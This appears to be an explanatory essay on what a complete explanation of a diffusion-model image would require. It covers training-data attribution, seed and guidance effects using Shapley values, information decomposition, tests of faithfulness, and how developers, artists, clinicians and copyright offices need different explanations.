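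Training pictures of rare concepts also have few substitutes. If only five pictures show an invented character, removing all five should matter a lot, whereas removing five pictures of dogs probably wouldn't. The customization benchmark deliberately creates this situation, which may be why attribution works so well there.

For an artist's style, the natural group is the artist's whole portfolio. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a model would behave if it had not been trained on such a group by making the full model unlearn it. On CIFAR-10 and on artistic styles in Stable Diffusion, this method identified the main contributing groups more reliably than visual similarity or gradient scores. On CIFAR-10, it was also about 100 times faster than retraining without each group in turn.

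The same lead researchers later designed a model from which a source's influence can be removed exactly. In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) freeze a base model and train a separate adapter on each source, such as one artist's portfolio. A fixed rule combines the adapters, using only the prompt, the state of generation and the adapters themselves. Removing an adapter gives exactly the model they would get by rebuilding without that source, so rerunning generation from the same noise shows what the source changed.

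Earlier designs with the same guarantee often failed to use the right sources. For prompts that required both an invented character and a particular artist's style, the new design used both in up to 64 percent of pictures, while earlier designs did so in at most 26 percent. Removing a source mainly changed the pictures that relied on it.

The method works only for models built this way from the start, and it can't remove anything from the base model's training data. If the prompt were "a dog on a beach" and the sources included no relevant artist or character, the model would rely mostly on its base. Dropping adapters would then reveal almost nothing about which photographs helped put the dog on the left.

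## What would a complete explanation of one image have to contain?

The starting noise, prompt, guidance and training images can all help to put a dog on the left of a picture. A classifier makes a single decision when it labels a photograph, as Schneider points out in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024), but a generator makes one for every aspect of its output, which may contain millions of bits. Nobody could follow the reasons for all these decisions, so one has to choose a feature to explain before combining the evidence about what produced it.

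### A feature and a contrast

Measuring the feature requires a rule that always gives the same answer for the same image. "The dog is on the left" could mean that an object detector's box around the dog is centred left of the picture's midline. The rule also has to cover pictures with two dogs or none, because some reruns will produce them. If a picture without a dog counts as "not on the left", a factor that makes the dog disappear will look like one that moves it to the right.

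The question also has to specify an alternative to what the image shows. The word "dog" helps explain why the picture contains a dog rather than an empty beach. It doesn't explain why the dog is on the left rather than the right, for which the starting noise is a better candidate. Why the dog is on the left rather than in the centre may have a third explanation, for instance that photographers often place their subjects off-centre and the model learned this pattern from their pictures.

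### A record of the run

A complete explanation also needs a record detailed enough to generate the image again. The record should include the exact weights, the sampler, its list of noise levels, and the guidance scale at every step. It should also include the starting noise itself, not just the seed, and any random draws a stochastic sampler added later. It should give the prompt as it reached the text encoder, after any rewriting by a language model.

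Schneider uses "lineage" for a wider record that also covers who supplied the data and who built the model. These details matter when several companies have contributed to one system. Users of a closed service usually have only their prompt and the finished picture, so they can't meet even the narrower requirement.

An easy way to check that the record is complete is to generate the image from it again. If the dog moves, something is missing from the record. The two images may not match pixel for pixel, though, because different processors round numbers slightly differently, and near a boundary between two outcomes even a rounding error could move the dog.

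### What to compare each factor with

A claim that the starting noise put the dog on the left implies that the dog would not have been there with some other noise. The explanation has to specify that other noise, and give a similar reference value for every other factor.

Using "no noise" for comparison means starting from an array of zeros, which is unlike any starting state in training and often leads to flat or striped pictures. Comparing the dog with such a picture would show how the network handles a strange input but would reveal little about what the original noise did.

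*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for text. Many tests replace a word with zeros or a random token to see how much it mattered, but the change in output may only reflect the model's response to unfamiliar input. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, generates text by diffusion and is trained with words hidden behind a special mask, so the mask represents a missing word in a way that is familiar to the model.

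Image models have something similar for prompts, since training for classifier-free guidance includes examples with no prompt. "No prompt" is still a poor reference for the dog's position, because most pictures generated without a prompt won't contain a dog. The network's unprompted estimates also tend to be much cruder, so the comparison would mix the effect of the words with a general loss of quality. A better test of the word "beach" is to compare "a dog on a beach" with "a dog in a park", which keeps the dog and changes only the setting.

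A suitable reference for the starting noise is another ordinary sample, or the average over many samples. Using one sample gives a definite comparison between two pictures, while using the average shows what this noise does that typical noise doesn't.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a stochastic sampler generates "a dog on a beach" many times. Here the seed fixes only the starting noise, and the later random draws differ each time. These invented numbers give the chance that the dog ends up on the left:

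| | No extra guidance (w = 1) | With guidance (w = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference seed | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| This seed | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Together, this seed and guidance raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.9, but how much of the increase is due to each depends on which we change first. If we change the seed first, it adds 0.4, and guidance then adds another 0.4. If we switch on guidance first, it adds only 0.1, and the seed then adds 0.7.

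Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game, average over the possible orders:

seed: ½ × (0.4 + 0.7) = 0.55

guidance: ½ × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.25

The shares add up to 0.8. Part of that total appears only when both factors are present. On its own, the seed adds 0.4 and guidance adds 0.1, so the interaction between them is

0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3

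The Shapley rule gives half of this to each factor. The seed gets 0.4 + 0.15 and guidance gets 0.1 + 0.15.

Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, and it can hide whether both factors were necessary or either was enough. With a deterministic sampler, each of the four chances is either 0 or 1. Suppose the dog is on the left only when this seed and guidance are both present. Each factor then gets a share of 0.5, and the interaction is +1. Now suppose either factor alone is enough to put the dog on the left. Each share is again 0.5, but the interaction is −1. Switching off guidance would move the dog in the first case but not in the second. An explanation should therefore report the shares together with the interaction or, better still, with the four original chances.

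The result also depends on the reference seed. Suppose a second reference seed puts the dog on the left with a chance of 0.4 without guidance and 0.8 with it. The original picture and its seed are the same as before, but the shares change:

| Compared with | Seed's share | Guidance's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reference seed | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Second reference seed | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
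| Average of the two | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.15 |

The seed matters more than guidance in the first row, less in the second, and equally in the third. All three results are correct, so a claim that the seed was "69 percent responsible" (0.55 divided by 0.8) is meaningful only if it is given with the reference.

One would have to estimate the chances by generating images. With 100 independent runs for each of the four combinations, the seed's share of 0.55 would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the interaction of 0.3 would have one of about 0.08. Every extra factor doubles the number of combinations, so five factors would need 32 combinations, or 3,200 images at 100 runs each.

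For n factors, let v(S) be the chance of a dog on the left when the factors in set S keep their actual values and all others take their reference values. The share of factor i is then

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The shares always add up to the difference between the actual chance and the reference chance.

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to people who contribute training images, such as artists. An exact calculation would require training a new model for every subset of contributors. To avoid this, *SurrogateSHAP* keeps the full model and generates images only from prompts that belong to the contributors in a given subset. It then scores the images, fits decision trees to the scores, and calculates the Shapley values from the trees.

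The shortcut assumes that removing some contributors would barely change what the model draws for the others' prompts. That assumption would fail if the model had learned to draw one artist's dogs mainly from another artist's work. The values also describe a whole collection of generated images, such as its average aesthetic score or diversity, so they don't divide the credit for a single image.

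### Information that factors share

Another approach measures what one can infer from a factor. In *DiffusionPID* (2024), Zawar, Dewan and colleagues apply partial information decomposition to the words of a prompt. The information that a prompt c provides about an image x is log p(x|c) − log p(x), which is large when the prompt makes that image much more probable. With D_c and D_u as the denoised estimates with and without the prompt, their formula becomes

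log p(x|c) − log p(x) = ∫ E‖D_c − D_u‖²/σ³ dσ

E is the average over random noise added to the image. In the model with two possible images, a prompt for +1 gives exactly log 2, or one bit, because it rules out one of two equally likely images.

Zawar and colleagues split the information provided by two words into four parts. Two are unique parts, one for each word, which the other word doesn't provide. The redundant part is information that both provide, as "queen" and "crown" do about the region of the face and crown. The joint part, or synergy, appears only when the words occur together. For instance, "bat" could mean an animal, but adding "baseball" makes clear which kind of bat to draw.

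They used the redundant part to look for bias in Stable Diffusion 2.1, pairing 188 occupations with "male" and "female". On a scale from 0 to 1, "doctor" had a redundancy of 0.87 with "male" and 0.09 with "female".

The difficulty is that there are four parts but only three measurements, namely the information from each word alone and from both together. One part therefore needs a definition of its own. Zawar and colleagues define the redundant part as

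min[−log p(yᵢ)] − min[−log p(yᵢ|x)]

where each minimum is over the two words y₁ and y₂. If the words are equally probable beforehand, this equals the larger of their two individual amounts of information.

The same rule can be tried on the invented dog. Let one coin toss choose between this seed and the first reference seed, and another switch guidance on or off. The overall chance of a dog on the left is then 0.425. Learning that the run used this seed raises it to 0.7, which is log₂(0.7/0.425) = 0.72 bits of information. Learning that guidance was on provides 0.37 bits, and learning both provides 1.08. The rule splits the total as follows:

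| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| Unique to the seed | 0.00 |
| Unique to guidance | −0.35 |
| Redundant | 0.72 |
| Joint | 0.71 |

The seed has the larger Shapley share but no unique information, and guidance has a negative amount of unique information. Zawar and colleagues designed their method for words, and a different definition of redundancy would give different numbers. The example still shows that the two approaches aren't interchangeable, because Shapley shares divide the effect of changing the factors, while this decomposition divides what an observer learns from knowing them. The effect of changing the factors is more direct evidence of what put the dog on the left.

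### Faithful, complete and minimal

Schneider's survey lists the standard requirements for an explanation. The explanation should be faithful, meaning it accurately reflects how the model arrived at the output. It should also be complete, containing every relevant factor, and minimal, containing nothing else. Schneider adds that completeness becomes less realistic as models and their outputs grow.

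Madsen and colleagues turn faithfulness into two conditions that one can test. The first is agreement. If an explanation implies that some intervention will change the output by Δ̂, and the measured change is Δ, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for a tolerance ξ chosen in advance. The other condition is validity, which requires the test to use states that the model's training covered. An array of zeros as starting noise fails it. For changes to internal activations, validity means staying within the range that occurs in ordinary runs. They also ask how much of the output the named factors account for, and want the remainder reported. This gives completeness a number.

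Shapley shares fail the agreement test if someone reads them as predictions. Guidance has a share of 0.25 in the first comparison, but switching it off with the original seed lowers the chance of a dog on the left by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5. The seed has a share of 0.55, but replacing it with guidance on lowers the chance by 0.7. The four chances in the table predict both drops correctly.

A test for minimality has to remove factors together as well as one at a time. If replacing "beach" with "park" leaves the chance at 0.9, the explanation can leave out the beach. But suppose again that either this seed or guidance would be enough to put the dog on the left. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, but leaving out both would discard the whole explanation.

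Agreement between two explanation methods can't replace these tests. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed compared several methods on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Each method ranked 116 internal features by their importance for judging whether a film review was positive. In the test with a small nonlinear classifier, three of the methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. But when the researchers changed the features and measured the effect on the model's output, the methods' rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of that effect and did not reliably predict its direction.

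Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change their sentiment, so they knew what had caused each change. When they added a positive or negative clause, the methods picked out the affected features reasonably well, scoring 0.79 where chance is 0.5. When they deleted a sentiment word, the score was 0.52. Methods like these may therefore do worse on questions about absence, such as why the beach has no umbrella, though nobody has shown that the result holds for image models.

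### How the available explanations measure up

A replay of the denoising path is a nearly complete explanation of an image, but it is far from minimal. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 noisy states contain about 819,000 numbers. These states show when the dog became visible, but a researcher can't use them alone to predict what would happen with a different seed or guidance scale. To make that prediction, the researcher has to start from a saved state, change something, and generate the rest again.

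Attention maps are much shorter, but a map can be faithful or unfaithful only once someone uses it to make a prediction, for example that blocking attention to the word "dog" on the left side of the image would move the dog to the right.

Adding an editing direction to the model's latent space tests the prediction that it will move the dog. The direction can pass the agreement test for edits without explaining why the dog was originally where it was. A very strong edit, such as those that moved objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, may also fail the validity test.

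Circuit tracing does better on completeness because its results include what it leaves unexplained. The validity of its main interventions is harder to defend, because multiplying a feature's activation by −80 takes the network well outside its normal range. Swapping in activations from a second run with the same noise is a more natural test, although mixing activations from two ordinary runs can also put the network in an unusual state.

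Listing training images as an explanation implies that removing them and retraining the model would change the picture. Retraining is a valid test because the new model has adapted to the reduced dataset, but it takes a lot of compute. For ordinary subjects, thousands of photographs may share the influence, so a complete list is unlikely to be short.

None of these explanations covers the seed, guidance, activations and training data together. The explanations also overlap, because the starting noise affects the image through the activations, and the training data affects it through the weights that compute them. Adding an attention head's share to the seed's share would therefore count part of the same cause twice. A complete explanation would have to separate the factors that someone can choose before the run from the internal steps through which they act.

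### What researchers have studied

Lakhani and colleagues reviewed 81 interpretability studies, selected from 1,489 records. Thirty-five analysed latent spaces, including 20 that looked at internal activations. Another 16 attributed images to data, and 14 examined how denoising unfolds. However, the review's detailed classification puts 15 studies under denoising, of which five analyse existing models and ten build interpretability into the model or its training.

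The "data" category is broad. Ten of its 16 studies concern inputs, mainly the words of the prompt, and only five trace images to training examples. The remaining study identifies which kind of model produced an image.

The classification has no category for the starting noise or for guidance. Each study appears under only one heading, so research on these factors may be listed under others, but a reader would have no obvious place to look for how the seed and guidance interact. Only four of the studies cover transformers, and the review predates the work on circuits in FLUX and the activation oracles for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

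Lakhani and colleagues also found no standard way to evaluate explanations. Researchers still relied heavily on FID and a similar measure of image quality, the Inception Score, but a method can produce excellent pictures even when its explanation of why they look as they do is wrong.

### A score called faithfulness

Without a standard, the word "faithfulness" can end up attached to quite different measurements. In *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models* (2026), Dey and Saikia trained a diffusion model on 11,860 breast MRI images and tried to explain its synthetic scans with prototypes. A prototype is a typical local pattern that a separate network learns from real images. Three such networks compared each synthetic scan with their prototypes, and Dey and Saikia gave each network a faithfulness score:

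F = (1/m) Σ aⱼrⱼ

Here m is the number of prototypes, the weight aⱼ is the estimated influence of prototype j, and rⱼ is the correlation between that prototype and the matching region of the scan. The three networks scored 0.1534, 0.1420 and 0.0965, and Dey and Saikia conclude that the highest-scoring one gives the most reliable explanations.

The weights add up to 1 and no correlation can exceed 1, so F can't be higher than 1/m. With ten prototypes, a perfect match would score only 0.1. If the researchers used the formula as printed, a score of 0.1534 is possible only with six prototypes or fewer. A network with more prototypes would also score lower for equally good matches, so the ranking is meaningful only if all three networks had the same number.

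A larger problem is that the formula measures resemblance, using only the finished scan and the prototypes. An identical scan from a hospital machine would receive the same score, although no diffusion model had produced it. By Madsen and colleagues' definition, the score is not evidence of faithfulness until someone tests a prediction. One test would be to remove the training scans behind the most influential prototype, retrain the diffusion model, and generate again from the same noise. Another would be to change the breast outline given to the model as input, which probably explains much of the scan's overall shape.

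### Who needs which explanation

Schneider notes that generative models have much more varied users than earlier AI systems, and that explanations need to suit those users' purposes. The requirements above still apply, but different users will choose different features, contrasts and references.

A developer fixing a fault usually cares about many images at once. If a model keeps drawing a fifth cup when the prompt asks for four, the developer needs a cause that recurs across seeds and prompts, because a fix for one picture may be useless for the next. Averages over seeds are the right reference, and it can be worth the effort to trace the fault to a circuit or a group of training images. The developer also has the weights, and often the training data, which most other people don't have.

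For an artist who wants the dog on the right, the useful explanation identifies the smallest change that moves it and preserves the rest of the picture. That change could be a different seed, two extra words in the prompt or an editing direction. An editing direction can serve this purpose even if it played no part in the original run and so doesn't explain how the image was produced.

A clinician who sees a bright spot in a synthetic scan has more at stake. The spot could come from the medical report used as the prompt, from the starting noise, or from a memorised scan of a real patient. Generating the scan again with many seeds would help separate the first two. A spot that appears almost every time probably comes from the report or from the model's general tendencies, while one that appears with only some seeds depends on the noise. Checking for a memorised scan requires searching the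 training data.

Better-looking medical images aren't necessarily easier to explain. In *Trade-Offs in Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models between Accuracy and Interpretability*, Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of adapting a general image model to medical data. They found a trade-off between interpretability and standard measures of image quality, and training the text encoder along with the rest of the model reduced interpretability.

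A copyright office has to decide how much of a picture its user determined. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office said that copyright can protect generated output only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. Creatively arranging or modifying the output can qualify, but merely providing prompts does not. The Office reasons that with current technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). In a related passage, reproduced in Writer Beware's *Generative AI and Copyrightability*, it points to the "gaps between prompts and resulting outputs".

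One of the US Copyright Office's examples was a generated picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, or mention the human hand that appeared in the picture.

A single picture can show that the prompt left these details open, but measuring how far the prompt controls them requires generating pictures from many seeds. If the cat's breed changes from seed to seed, the prompt has little control over it. If the breed stays the same in 95 pictures out of 100, the prompt causally controls it, but the user still didn't choose it, because the prompt triggered a default from the training data.

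Conversely, someone might generate 500 pictures and keep the only one in which the cat has exactly the right expression. Nothing in the prompt determined that expression, but the user chose which picture to keep. Reruns can establish both facts. Whether either amounts to authorship is a question for copyright law.
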